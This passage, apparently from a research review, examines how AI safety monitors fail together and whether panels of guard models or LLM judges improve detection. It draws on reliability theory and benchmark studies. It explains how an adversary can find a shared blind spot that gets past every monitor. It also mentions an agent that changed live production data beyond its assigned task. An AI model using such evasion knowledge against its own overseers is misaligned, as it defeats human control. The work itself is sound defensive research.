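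The effective number of monitors is a poor guide to rare joint misses under the any-flag rule, because it describes how much an average varies, not how often every monitor misses. For example, two monitors with *ρ* = 0.4 count as 1.43 effective monitors. If each misses 1% of unsafe cases, raising 1% to the power 1.43 gives an estimated joint miss rate of 0.14%, about a third of the true 0.41%.

A shared blind spot limits how much an ensemble can detect. For example, three monitors might each detect 80% of unsafe cases but all miss the same 10%. Each then misses another 10%, which is one ninth of the remaining cases. Even if those other misses are independent, the any-flag rule detects 89.9%, compared with 99.2% if all the misses were independent. Adding more monitors with the same blind spot could raise detection by only about 0.1 percentage points, to at most 90%.

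Even a weak monitor would help if it could catch unsafe cases in the blind spot. A fourth monitor like the first three leaves the miss rate at 10.0%, but one that detects only 30% of unsafe cases lowers it to 7.1% if it is as likely to catch those in the blind spot as any others.

Pairwise correlations can hide a blind spot like this. Any two of the three monitors both miss 11.1% of unsafe cases, a correlation of 0.44. But with the same miss rates and correlations, all three could miss together on anywhere from 2.2% to 11.1% of unsafe cases. To measure how often the whole ensemble fails, an operator has to count the cases that all three monitors miss.

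### Why independently built systems fail together

Separate teams can build monitors without any contact, and the monitors may still fail on the same cases, because some cases are hard for everyone. Engineers worked this out in the 1980s for a technique called N-version programming, in which several teams write a program from the same specification and the system takes the majority answer. (The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with many versions again, now that language models have made programs cheap to write.)

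The first formal account came from two researchers at NASA, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. Their model imagines all the programs that a population of programmers might write. The difficulty *θ*(*x*) of an input *x* is the share of those programs that fail on it. Two programs picked independently both fail on *x* with probability *θ*(*x*)². Averaged over all the inputs the system will meet, the chance that both fail is

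E[*θ*²] = (E[*θ*])² + Var(*θ*)

The first term is the rate at which the programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which can't be negative and is zero only if every input is equally hard. So when difficulty varies, even programs written completely independently fail together more often than the first term alone implies.

This can sound paradoxical, so Eckhardt and Lee offer an analogy with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another 60%. Someone picks the condition at random and then tosses both coins. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time, rather than the 25% expected if the results were independent, because one tail is evidence that the second condition holds. Similarly, one monitor's miss is evidence that the case is hard.

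The effect is much bigger when difficulty varies more. Suppose that 80% of unsafe cases are easy, so that each monitor misses 5% of them, and 20% are hard, so that each misses 80% of them. Each monitor detects 80% overall, as before, and the monitors err independently on any given case. Detection rates then compare as follows with those of monitors for which every case is equally hard:

| Monitors | Any flag, equal difficulty | Any flag, some hard cases | Majority, equal difficulty | Majority, some hard cases |
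|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 89.6% | 81.5% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 93.4% | 94.2% | 81.1% |
| 11 | over 99.99% | 98.3% | 98.8% | 80.2% |

Under the any-flag rule, each extra monitor still improves detection because it has some chance of catching a hard case, though it may also add false alarms. Under the majority rule, detection peaks at three monitors and then falls back towards 80%. The jury theorem explains the fall. Each monitor is right on hard cases only 20% of the time, so adding monitors makes the majority more likely to be wrong on those cases.

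Eckhardt and Lee found the same pattern for programs. In one of their examples, the system is most reliable with seven versions and gets worse with more. In another, the failure rate levels off at 5 in a million no matter how many versions vote, because some inputs cause at least half of all programs to fail. In a third, the average program fails on 1 input in 5,000 and no input causes more than a tenth of programs to fail. Even then, a vote among five versions cuts the failure rate by a factor of only about 100, compared with more than 100,000 if the versions failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of difficulty, so they assumed a distribution for each example. They thought the third was reasonable to expect in practice, but chose the first two to illustrate what a high rate of shared failures could do.

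Their model has every team working in the same way. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the teams use different methods, so that what is hard for one may be easy for another. If methods A and B have difficulties *θ*ᴬ and *θ*ᴮ, the chance that a program from each fails is

E[*θ*ᴬ]E[*θ*ᴮ] + Cov(*θ*ᴬ, *θ*ᴮ)

The covariance between two monitors' miss rates can be negative, so a pair can in theory do better than two independent monitors. For example, suppose that monitor A misses 5% of one half of unsafe cases and 35% of the other half, and that B has the reverse pattern. Each misses 20% overall. The share of unsafe cases missed by both monitors would be 6.3% for two monitors of type A, 4% for two independent monitors, and 1.8% for an A and a B.

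That is the best theoretical case for making monitors different, but Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in their review *Modelling software design diversity*, see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. They do think that different methods will always differ somewhat in what is hard for them. Two equally reliable methods should therefore beat using one of them twice when a single success is enough, as it is for monitors under the any-flag rule. The result does not carry over to majority votes, and they note that a two-out-of-three system built with different methods can be worse than one built with a single method. A method that produces much less reliable versions can also make a pair worse, however different it is.

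Both models describe averages over programs that might have been written. A particular pair may do much better or worse than average, so an operator can use the models to choose a design but still has to test the monitors in use.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson ran the best-known test of independence for their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to write a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. All the students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter out the same faults everywhere. This produced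 27 programs, nine from Virginia and eighteen from Irvine.

Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests. Each run produced 241 values, and any wrong value counted as a failure. Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs.

But the programs failed together about ten times as often as independence predicts. On 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed, and on two of those inputs eight did. Given each program's own failure rate, independence predicts about 126 such inputs. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, so chance can't explain it. Being taught in the same classroom can't explain it either, because programs from both universities failed on the same inputs.

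The faults behind these failures were mostly subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but fails in borderline cases when the computer rounds. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. This omission made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson later reported that many of the coinciding failures came from faults that looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs. The inputs themselves were hard, much as Eckhardt and Lee's model supposes.

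Defenders of N-version programming criticized the experiment for years. Most of this came from Algirdas Avizienis, whose group at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), had developed the technique, and from three former students. They objected that the programming process was casual, the testing too light and the problem too small to allow much diversity. They also had a competing result from an experiment with six programs, in which the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

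In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates, though they conceded that one comparison might be unfair because its test inputs may have been harder. They also argued that counting identical faults does not show whether programs fail independently, since different faults can make programs fail on the same input, and that the UCLA group had never tested for independence. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed algorithms, which left the programmers less room to write different programs.

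The most telling reply came from a group led by Eckhardt that included one of the critics. They ran the same kind of analysis on 20 programs from four universities, written by a method close to UCLA's. They also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently, so Knight and Leveson were clearly right on that narrow question.

They had claimed no more than that, and their data also show a benefit from N-version programming. A single program failed on about 700 inputs per million on average, while a majority of three failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, a majority of three would have failed on about one input per million, based on their individual failure counts. Voting therefore removed about 94% of failures but left almost 40 times as many as independence would have. These figures are averages, and Littlewood and colleagues note that some groups of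 three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

How far this applies to monitors is a matter of judgement. The students' programs failed on fewer than one input in a thousand, while monitors often miss several in a hundred. But language models share much of their training text, whereas the students learned to program separately.

Testing can't easily show that failures are independent when the required failure rate is very low. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no feasible experiment could justify assuming independence in software on which lives depend. The problem is similar but milder for monitors. If two monitors each miss 1% of unsafe cases and fail independently, both will miss the same case 0.01% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the joint miss rate is no higher than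 that takes about 30,000 unsafe cases without a single joint miss.

### When an adversary chooses the cases

Every rate so far is an average over cases that arrive at random. Littlewood and colleagues stress that a program's reliability is specific to its environment and that results from one environment do not predict those in another, and an adversary changes the environment on purpose. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* credits a 2004 paper by Littlewood and Strigini with applying the theory of redundant systems to security, where the attacker is the common cause of failure.

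In the example with hard cases, three monitors under the any-flag rule detect 89.8% of unsafe outputs when one case in five is hard, but 48.8% when an attacker produces only hard ones. An attacker who can try ten different hard cases, with no penalty for being flagged, gets at least one through 99.9% of the time. The three monitors that share a complete blind spot miss 10% of ordinary unsafe cases, but an attacker who finds the blind spot gets past all of them every time. That would still be true if the blind spot covered only one ordinary case in 100,000, and a random test set would probably contain no example of it.

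The joint-miss formula still holds under attack, but its miss rates and correlation are now those for the attacker's cases, which may be hard to measure. One way to test the monitors is to have an adaptive adversary attack each one separately, and to record which harmful requests get through. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* points out that this shows whether the same requests can get past each monitor in versions adjusted to that monitor, but not whether any one version would get past them all. One monitor may catch an output that another passes, so monitors that are each easy to beat alone can be harder to beat together. Only an attack on the whole ensemble measures how much harder.

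## Benchmark tests of single monitors

The best single monitors catch about 95% of harmful content in clear-cut cases, and an ensemble has to beat that to be worth running. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 monitors from 17 developers. None of the three researchers sells monitors. They used 1,100 harmful prompts, spread evenly over 11 kinds of harm, and 300 harmless ones. Two of the researchers approved every prompt, and the researchers left out borderline cases. In content moderation, which covered both prompts and replies, the best guard models and the best general-purpose models detected 93–96% of harmful content at similarly low false-positive rates. The guard models typically ran about five times faster.

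The test has only 300 harmless prompts, too few to show whether a monitor's false-positive rate is low enough for detecting rare harms. A monitor that flagged none of them could still have an underlying false-positive rate of 1%, and at that rate almost all of its alarms for rare harms would be false.

There are few independent comparisons like this one. Waibl and colleagues point out that the vendor that publishes another index, covering 24 systems, ranks its own products first in most categories. Other published scores come from tests of whether a chatbot refuses harmful requests. The prompts in those tests are often tuned against one particular chatbot, so a monitor's score partly reflects that chatbot's weaknesses.

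A year earlier, general models were well ahead. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, tested general models and commercial or open-source safety products on 990 plain prompts, ranging from benign to harmful, and on more than 5,000 disguised versions. GPT-4 labelled the prompts, and human reviewers checked the harmful and borderline ones. Some of the results were:

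| Monitor | Plain harmful prompts detected | Disguised harmful prompts detected | False-positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 76.4% | 60.5% | 0.7% |
| NeMo (NVIDIA) | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% |
| Lakera Guard | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% |
| LLM Guard (ProtectAI) | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% |

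(The published table has the headings of its two detection columns the other way round, which contradicts the study's own results by harm category.)

NeMo matched GPT-4 on plain prompts but raised about twelve times as many false alarms. LLM Guard caught most of the disguised prompts but almost none of the plain ones, so it had evidently learned to recognize disguises rather than harmful content. By 2026 the best guard models had caught up with general models in content moderation, but general models still had a higher median detection rate on three of the four sets of disguised prompts in *BELLS-O*, and a lower median false-positive rate.

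### New prompts and other languages

A monitor can score much lower on prompts its developers have not seen. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts, most from public collections and 145 written for the study. The best model overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. The smallest drop among the ten models was 6.5 percentage points.

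These accuracies count both harmful and harmless prompts, and the two sets had different mixtures. About 60% of the public prompts were harmful, compared with 93% of the new ones, so a monitor that tends to label prompts safe would do worse on the new set even if nothing else changed. The mixture can't explain the whole drop, because Qwen3Guard must have caught at least 84% of the harmful public prompts, even if it passed every harmless one, but no more than about 36% of the harmful new prompts. Young suspects that the public prompts were in the training data. But the new prompts were also meant to be subtler than the usual test material, which could account for some of the difference.

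The Llama Guard models in Young's test passed 97–99% of harmless prompts but caught only 4.5–21.8% of harmful ones. In the test by Mariaccia and colleagues, a later version, Llama Guard 4, had an average detection rate of about 63% across harm categories. Differences between the test sets may account for much of that gap, so a detection rate on one benchmark poorly predicts the rate on another.

*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even sharper drop. It measures detectors by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which runs from 0 to 1. One detector scored 1.000 on a test set that overlapped with public data and 0.000 on 200 unseen prompts, so it caught none of the harmful ones. The paper attributes the drop to memorisation. But the detector appears to come from ProtectAI, whose LLM Guard also caught almost no plain harmful prompts, so the detector may not have been built to catch such prompts.

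Scores also vary by language. In *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, every model family scored highest on the English baseline, where the best reached an F1 of 0.986. A guard chosen for its English results may therefore perform worse in other languages.

*Exstill* (2026) has the largest of these comparisons by number of cases, with 72,229 items from 21 public benchmarks in six languages. It includes the developers' own guard models. The larger one scored within a point of Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B on a 100-point F1 scale but flagged 9.8% of harmless content, less than half Qwen3Guard's rate. The F1 scores are somewhat generous because some guards can answer "controversial", and for each benchmark the developers counted that answer as safe or unsafe, whichever gave the better score.

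Multilingual tests may cover a narrower range of harms than they appear to. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) relies on two multilingual test sets, both translated from English prompts. These can test whether a guard recognises a familiar harm in another language, but not whether it recognises harms that rarely come up in English.

### Long contexts and the Gemini probes

Google's probes for Gemini are designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues measured errors separately for short prompts, multi-turn conversations and very long prompts, because a probe that did well on one often failed on another. Security experts wrote or labelled the short prompts, and the conversations were synthetic. The long prompts were mostly computer code, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the long attack prompts, a harmful request came before the code, after it or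 just before its last part.

The table's false-positive rates for short and multi-turn inputs were measured on harmless discussions of security, which resemble attacks, and those for long inputs were measured on ordinary coding requests. On short ordinary coding requests, all five monitors had false-positive rates of about 1% or less.

| Monitor | False positives: short | Multi-turn | Long | Misses: short | Multi-turn | Long |
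|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 14.1% | 19.7% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 13.5% | 6.1% |
| Linear probe | 11.4% | 8.2% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 63.3% | 99.1% |
| Attention probe | 10.1% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 35.9% | 87.9% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 7.0% | 4.9% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 29.3% | 1.3% |
| Selected probe | 6.7% | 11.5% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 26.3% | 3.0% |

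The linear probe scores each token and averages the scores, so a short harmful request barely changes the average when it sits among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. The attention probe gives some tokens more weight than others, but it still takes an average. Using the highest-scoring tokens instead solves this problem but can cause false alarms, because a long prompt has more harmless tokens that might score high. One probe of this kind caught all of the long attacks but also flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

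The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected takes a weighted average over each run of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest average. It missed only 3.0% of long attacks, although they trained it on no long prompts. An attention probe trained on long prompts performed equally well, but training it took 22 times the resources.

Multi-turn conversations remained a problem. The selected probe missed about a quarter of the attacks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed fewer but flagged a fifth of the harmless conversations. The false-positive rates for these conversations are rough estimates because the set apparently had only 61 harmless conversations, as all the rates are multiples of 1/61.

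Kramár and colleagues then combined the probe with Flash in a cascade that sent Flash only the cases where the probe was uncertain. They measured overall error as a weighted average in which a false positive on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a miss. When about 8% of cases went to Flash, the cascade had a lower overall error than either monitor alone. A cheaper setting, at roughly one-fiftieth of Flash's cost, still had a lower overall error than Flash alone.

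A cascade like this can beat Flash only if the probe is right on some prompts that Flash gets wrong, so the result suggests that the two monitors make partly different errors. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because the error bars mostly overlap and the researchers drew the cascade's cost curve by trying different thresholds on the test data.

### Anthropic's 2025 classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of guard models that Anthropic fine-tuned from its own Claude models. One checks the user's input, while the other scores the reply as it is generated and can stop it at any token. Language models generate the training examples from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The next generation was the cascade in *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

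The main automated test used 5,681 attempts to extract chemical-weapons information with techniques absent from the training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of the attempts on its own and 95% with the classifiers. On 5,000 ordinary conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. The 95% figure is limited in scope because all the attempts aimed at the same ten questions, and it depends on language models' judgments of which attempts succeeded.

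The false-positive rate depended heavily on the type of question. The classifiers blocked 3.4% of 1,000 harmless chemistry queries from real users, in addition to those the model itself refused. The false-positive rate was 1.5% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a general exam benchmark, and 26% on chemistry questions from GPQA, which are written at expert level. The classifiers could therefore have made the system close to unusable for chemists while barely affecting the average user.

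Sharma and colleagues also measured how much the output classifier added to the input classifier in an earlier prototype. On a sample of prompts from people paid to break the system, attacks succeeded about 14% of the time with the model's safety training alone, 2% with the input classifier and 0.5% with both classifiers. The output classifier therefore stopped about three quarters of the attacks that the input classifier missed. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so the result is a poor guide to what a second monitor adds at a usable threshold.

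### Judges with different standards

Benchmark prompts are usually labeled as harmful or harmless. Real requests are often less clear-cut, and general-purpose models used as judges can disagree about them. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on 300 replies about regulated advice, such as finance, and automated decisions, such as hiring, and on 56 replies to requests involving explicit harm, such as violence. The judges answered six questions about each reply, including whether it was safe, was a refusal and gave enough warnings. The researchers then repeated the test with translations into five languages.

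Krippendorff's alpha measures how much the judges agreed, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. When they judged whether a reply was safe, alpha for explicit harm ranged from 0.42 in Telugu to 0.61 in French, while alpha for regulated advice was slightly below zero in every language. The judges agreed much more on whether a reply to an explicit harmful request was a refusal, with an alpha of about 0.9.

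Alpha can be low even when judges usually give the same answer, if nearly all the answers are "safe". In English, the judges agreed 74% of the time on whether regulated advice was safe. Claude Haiku 4.5 could account for most of the disagreement. It called most of these replies unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all. Five of the fifteen possible pairs of judges include Haiku, so if it differed from the other five judges on most replies, that alone would lower average agreement to about 74%.

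That looks more like a difference in policy than an oversight. An operator might be able to fix it by telling the judges whether financial advice is allowed. The study has no human labels, so we can't tell whether Haiku or the other judges were right. The majority's verdict is also somewhat suspect, because GPT-4o mini wrote all the replies and, as a judge, apparently rated every piece of regulated advice safe.

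### Thresholds with a guarantee

A threshold that gives 1% false positives on one set of cases may give more on another. Bista and colleagues set Claude's threshold in the usual way, by aiming for 1% false positives on a validation set, but it gave 4.0% on the test set. Two standard methods of recalibrating the scores made no difference, because neither can separate the many cases that Claude scored the same.

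Risk control, or conformal calibration, sets the threshold with a margin for error. The operator collects *n* safe cases that played no part in building the monitor. If a threshold falsely flags *k* of them, the operator may use it for a false-positive limit of *ε* only if

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *ε*

and picks the most sensitive threshold that passes. With 1,000 safe cases and a limit of 1%, the monitor may flag at most nine. The extra 1 stands for the next case, which might also turn out to be a false alarm. This is the method that cut Claude's false-positive rate to 0.8%.

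The limit on the false-positive rate holds on average over the sets of cases that the operator might have collected, so one unlucky set can still give a threshold that lets the rate exceed it. Bista and colleagues found that with 100 calibration e-mails, their own classifier's false-positive rate averaged 0.6%, with a standard deviation just as large. Schirmer and colleagues also test a stricter version, which keeps the rate below the limit with a chosen probability but needs more data. For a 5% limit, the average version can work with as few as 19 safe cases, while Gao gives 59 for the stricter version at 95% confidence.

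Both versions assume that the calibration cases and future cases are exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same source and their order doesn't matter. When Bista and colleagues calibrated their classifier on legitimate mail from one collection and tested it on another, the false positive rate rose to 2.1%, above the 1% target. Changing the model or its prompt also requires recalibration. The guarantee covers only safe cases, so an attacker who disguises unsafe ones doesn't break it but may still lower the detection rate.

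The guarantee does not improve a monitor's ability to detect harm. Schirmer and colleagues applied the same method to two monitors of harmful conversations, and both stayed within their false-alarm limits. One, which its developers had fine-tuned on data from the same collection as the test, caught nearly all the harmful cases. The other, Llama Guard applied to multi-turn conversations, had a detection rate that stayed below 80%.

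Averaging several runs of one model can improve detection by producing finer-grained scores. When Bista and colleagues ran GPT-4o with some randomness, a single run detected 28.5% of phishing and spam at a false-positive rate of 0.5%, while the average of three runs detected 73.2% at the same rate. Averaging raised the number of distinct scores from 33 to 105, which allowed a better threshold. A panel of judges with coarse scores may gain in the same way, so an improvement over a single judge doesn't prove that the panel's members catch different unsafe outputs.

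### Weaknesses that several monitors may share

In the 2025 comparison by Mariaccia and colleagues, all six general models did worst on requests for expert advice, catching between 3% and 30% of them, though all six caught every request about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The two best on expert advice caught 30% each, so together they caught at most 60% of these requests, and every other pair caught less. Llama Guard 4 did worse than the general models on most other topics but caught 47% of the requests for expert advice, so it might be a more useful second monitor on this topic than another general model.

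The category had only about 30 prompts, and the models may have disagreed with its labels, as the judges disagreed about regulated advice. *BELLS-O* has no category of that name, so its 93–96% figures may not reflect this weakness.

Monitors can also misread text when they see it in an unusual context. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested guards on agents that act in a physical environment. Llama Guard gave false alarms on 2.7% of harmless tasks at the perception stage, but on 18.4% when it checked the agent's plan. The false alarm rate of EMBGuard, another guard model, rose from 18.1% to 26.8%. Both rates probably rose because the verbs in a detailed plan sound dangerous out of context. Showing EMBGuard what the agent saw brought its rate at the planning stage back down to 18.1%, but images also made it easier for attacks to get through.

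The problem is worse when a monitor reads a full record of an agent's work. *HINTBench* (2026) covers records in which the agent goes wrong without anyone attacking it. Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard and ShieldGemma each caught 0.25–10.5% of the unsafe records and passed 91–100% of the safe ones. Together, the three would catch at most about 21% of the unsafe records, even if no two caught the same one. Two other guards caught 91–96% but also flagged 86–93% of the safe records, so an any-flag ensemble that included either one would flag nearly every record.

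Monitors may also share a reliance on style. Bista and colleagues found that a simple text classifier correctly identified an e-mail's collection 97.7% of the time. A monitor trained on those e-mails could score well partly by recognising the collection, and a second monitor trained on them would probably learn the same shortcut. Waibl and colleagues tried to prevent a similar problem by paraphrasing the prompts that a language model had written for their test, in case monitors recognised that model's style.

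Labels can contain shared errors too. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that an English benchmark labelled too much benign content as harmful, which made its guard's miss rate look higher than it was. Labels from another language model can instead make a monitor's miss rate look lower than it is. In the comparison that GPT-4 won, GPT-4 had supplied the initial labels, although the researchers kept a separate set for testing it. For *BELLS-O*, Claude Haiku 4.5 screened the synthetic prompts before people chose among them. Harmful prompts that Haiku classified as harmless were therefore less likely to reach the test, and other language models may well miss the same prompts.

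## Experiments that add monitors to a panel

Whether a panel looks worthwhile depends on what it is compared with. If it beats its average member, it is safer than a monitor picked at random. But an operator with labelled cases can test the members and keep the best one, so the panel has to beat that member to be worth running. It should also beat repeated runs of a single model, because otherwise the gain may come from the extra computing rather than from differences between the members.

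The standard argument for panels of language models comes from *Replacing Judges with Juries*, a 2024 paper by Pat Verga and colleagues. They proposed replacing one large judge with several smaller models from different families. A panel like this costs less and should average out each model's biases, such as a preference for its own writing. The panels agreed with people more closely than a single large judge did, but the comparison covered the general quality and accuracy of answers, not safety.

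### Apollo Research's sixteen judges

The most detailed comparison of panels with repeated runs is *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), by the AI safety lab Apollo Research. The researchers took real sessions in which an AI agent wrote code, had a language model insert a failure into each one, and filtered out results that looked implausible. This left 2,904 sessions with five kinds of failure: exposed passwords or keys, exposed personal data, unauthorised deletions, ignored instructions, and a broad group of other security problems.

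Sixteen models read each session and scored its severity from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic and irreversible harm). They were told which kind of failure to look for, but not what the failure was or where it occurred. Apollo compared their scores with reference scores, mainly by rank correlation. This is 1 if a model ranks the sessions in the same order as the reference and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

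Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest rank correlation of any single judge, at 0.90. Averaging its scores with GPT-5.5's raised the correlation to 0.91, and adding Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.92. The typical distance from the reference score also shrank, from 0.90 points for GPT-5.5, the best single judge on that measure, to 0.85 for the same pair and 0.82 for the best trio.

The panel beat its best member only slightly. The trio with the highest rank correlation cost $0.89 per session, compared with $0.42 for Opus alone. Letting Opus reason before it answered raised its correlation by 0.012, about as much as adding GPT-5.5 did.

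Two cheap models together often beat one run of an expensive model. Apollo recommends a pair that costs 4.4 cents per session, though it lists one of the two, GPT-5.4 Nano, among the models that are rarely useful as single judges.

A second call to a different model almost always improved the scores more than a second call to the same model. Repeated runs cancel a model's random variation but leave its bias, and the strongest models vary little from run to run. Different models have different biases, which can partly offset each other. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to score too severely, while Claude models tended to be lenient. *Ensemble Monitoring for AI Control*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, also found that combining different monitors worked better than combining the same number of identical ones.

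The best panels of each size combined models from different providers. Apollo measured how far each judge's score was from the reference in every session and correlated these errors between judges. The correlation reached 0.78 between two Claude models and 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, but the Gemini models showed no such family pattern. By the Kish formula, two judges with an error correlation of 0.78 provide about as much information as 1.1 independent judges. Mixing model families brought no clear benefit in Leong's smaller test of safety classifiers.

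In two of the sessions, the average score was closer to the reference than the least accurate judge's score, but further from it than the most accurate judge's. In one, the agent was asked to fix a bug and write tests, but it also ran the full production pipeline and made changes to live data that were hard to reverse. The reference score was 8. Opus 4.8 gave it 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro 6 and GPT-5.5 7, an average of 6. In the other, the agent saved a website token in a configuration file and correctly noted that tokens of this type are public. The reference score was 2. Opus 4.8 gave it 3, Gemini 3.1 Pro 1 and GPT-5.5 7, an average of 3.7.

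If a score of 7 triggered an alarm, GPT-5.5 alone would have raised one in both sessions, correctly in the first and wrongly in the second. The average score would not have triggered an alarm in either session. All three judges scored the first session too low, so their average was also too low.

### How far to trust the gain

Apollo's reference scores also came from language models. Several models scored and reviewed each session in stages, with access to the details of the inserted failure, and the researchers adjusted the process until it matched their judgment in 99 of 100 sessions they checked by hand. A judge therefore does well by agreeing with the reference models. If the judge and the reference models share a bias, the study counts the resulting error as correct. Panels may have an extra advantage because the reference scores also combine several models' scores.

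The researchers also picked the best panels using the same sessions they used to report the results. Sixteen judges can form 120 pairs and 560 trios, and some will do well partly by luck, so Apollo treats the gains as an upper bound. Luck probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, because with 2,904 independent sessions, the standard error of a correlation near 0.90 would be only about 0.004.

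An operator also can't tell from a better ranking how many more failures a panel would catch. Apollo set no alarm threshold, so the study gives no detection or false-positive rates. It has little evidence about the worst failures, since only 45 sessions had a reference score of 10.

### Many checks by one model

Repeated runs can still be useful when a system can discard a bad reply and try again. In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol (2026) have several copies of one model check each reply. The copies can disagree because the model's answers are partly random. If too few approve, the system generates a new reply and checks that one.

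Suppose a share *b* of replies is bad, and a bad reply gets enough approvals with probability *p*ᵇ and a good one with probability *p*ᵍ. The share of accepted replies that are bad is then

*bp*ᵇ / (*bp*ᵇ + (1 − *b*)*p*ᵍ)

Watts and Sokol tried this on two tasks chosen because the model often failed at them. In one, a user insisted on a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, and GPT-4o-mini gave a wrong answer in 62 of 100 attempts. In the other, a customer-service chatbot built on GPT-3.5 had to keep a password secret, and it revealed the password in 11 of 50 replies. With six checkers, 15.6% of 1,000 accepted answers to the mathematics problem were wrong, and 3.2% of 1,000 accepted replies from the chatbot leaked the password. (The paper gives the threshold as four approvals out of six, but its predicted failure rates match its own formula only for a threshold of three.)

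A single checker is a fairer baseline. On the mathematics problem, the formula gives about 32% wrong answers with one checker, so the extra copies halved that rate.

On the password task, the extra copies apparently did not catch more leaks. The chatbot leaked the password in 168 of its 1,137 replies, and the panel accepted 32 of those, or 19%. A single checker had approved 18% of leaks in the earlier measurements, though that figure is rough because it comes from only 11 leaked replies. The panel did raise fewer false alarms, rejecting one of 969 safe replies, whereas a single checker would have rejected about 5%.

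If all leaks had been equally hard to spot, the panel would have accepted about 8% of them. It probably accepted more because some leaks are harder to spot than others, the same reason Eckhardt and Lee gave for programs. Most copies will approve certain leaks, so asking more copies doesn't help with those. Watts and Sokol's more cautious estimate allows for this by giving each sampled reply its own approval rate. That estimate was 4.2% leaks, compared with 2.2% for the simpler one.

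They also prove that the failure rate can fall exponentially as spending on checks rises. Extrapolating from their samples, they estimate that reducing the failure rate to one in a trillion would cost 109 times as much as using no checkers on the first task and 160 times as much on the second.

The proof assumes that, of all the replies the system could generate, the one that checkers approve most often is safe. Suppose they approve the best safe reply 95% of the time and the most convincing leak 90% of the time. With enough copies, a threshold of 93% will almost always separate the two. But if checkers approve some leak 97% of the time, no threshold can accept the safe reply and reject that leak, however many copies vote. Watts and Sokol acknowledge that no one can fully guarantee that the assumption holds when the number of possible replies is enormous. A sample of 50 or 100 replies is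 unlikely to include a rare leak that nearly every copy would approve.

### Juries and their best members

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested whether the case for juries holds for safety. They had 11 models from five families compare 2,303 pairs of replies and pick the safer one or call a tie. They formed three juries that decided by majority vote. One had the larger models from each family, one had the smaller models, and one had three models chosen because they agreed well with people, resisted misleading cues or had biases that might cancel out. The table shows how often each jury and its members agreed with human annotators.

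| Jury | Average member | Best member | Jury's vote |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Larger models | 68% | 71% | 71% |
| Smaller models | 66% | 69% | 70% |
| Three chosen models | 68% | 71% | 70% |

Every jury beat its average member by two to four percentage points, but only the jury of smaller models beat its best member, by one point.

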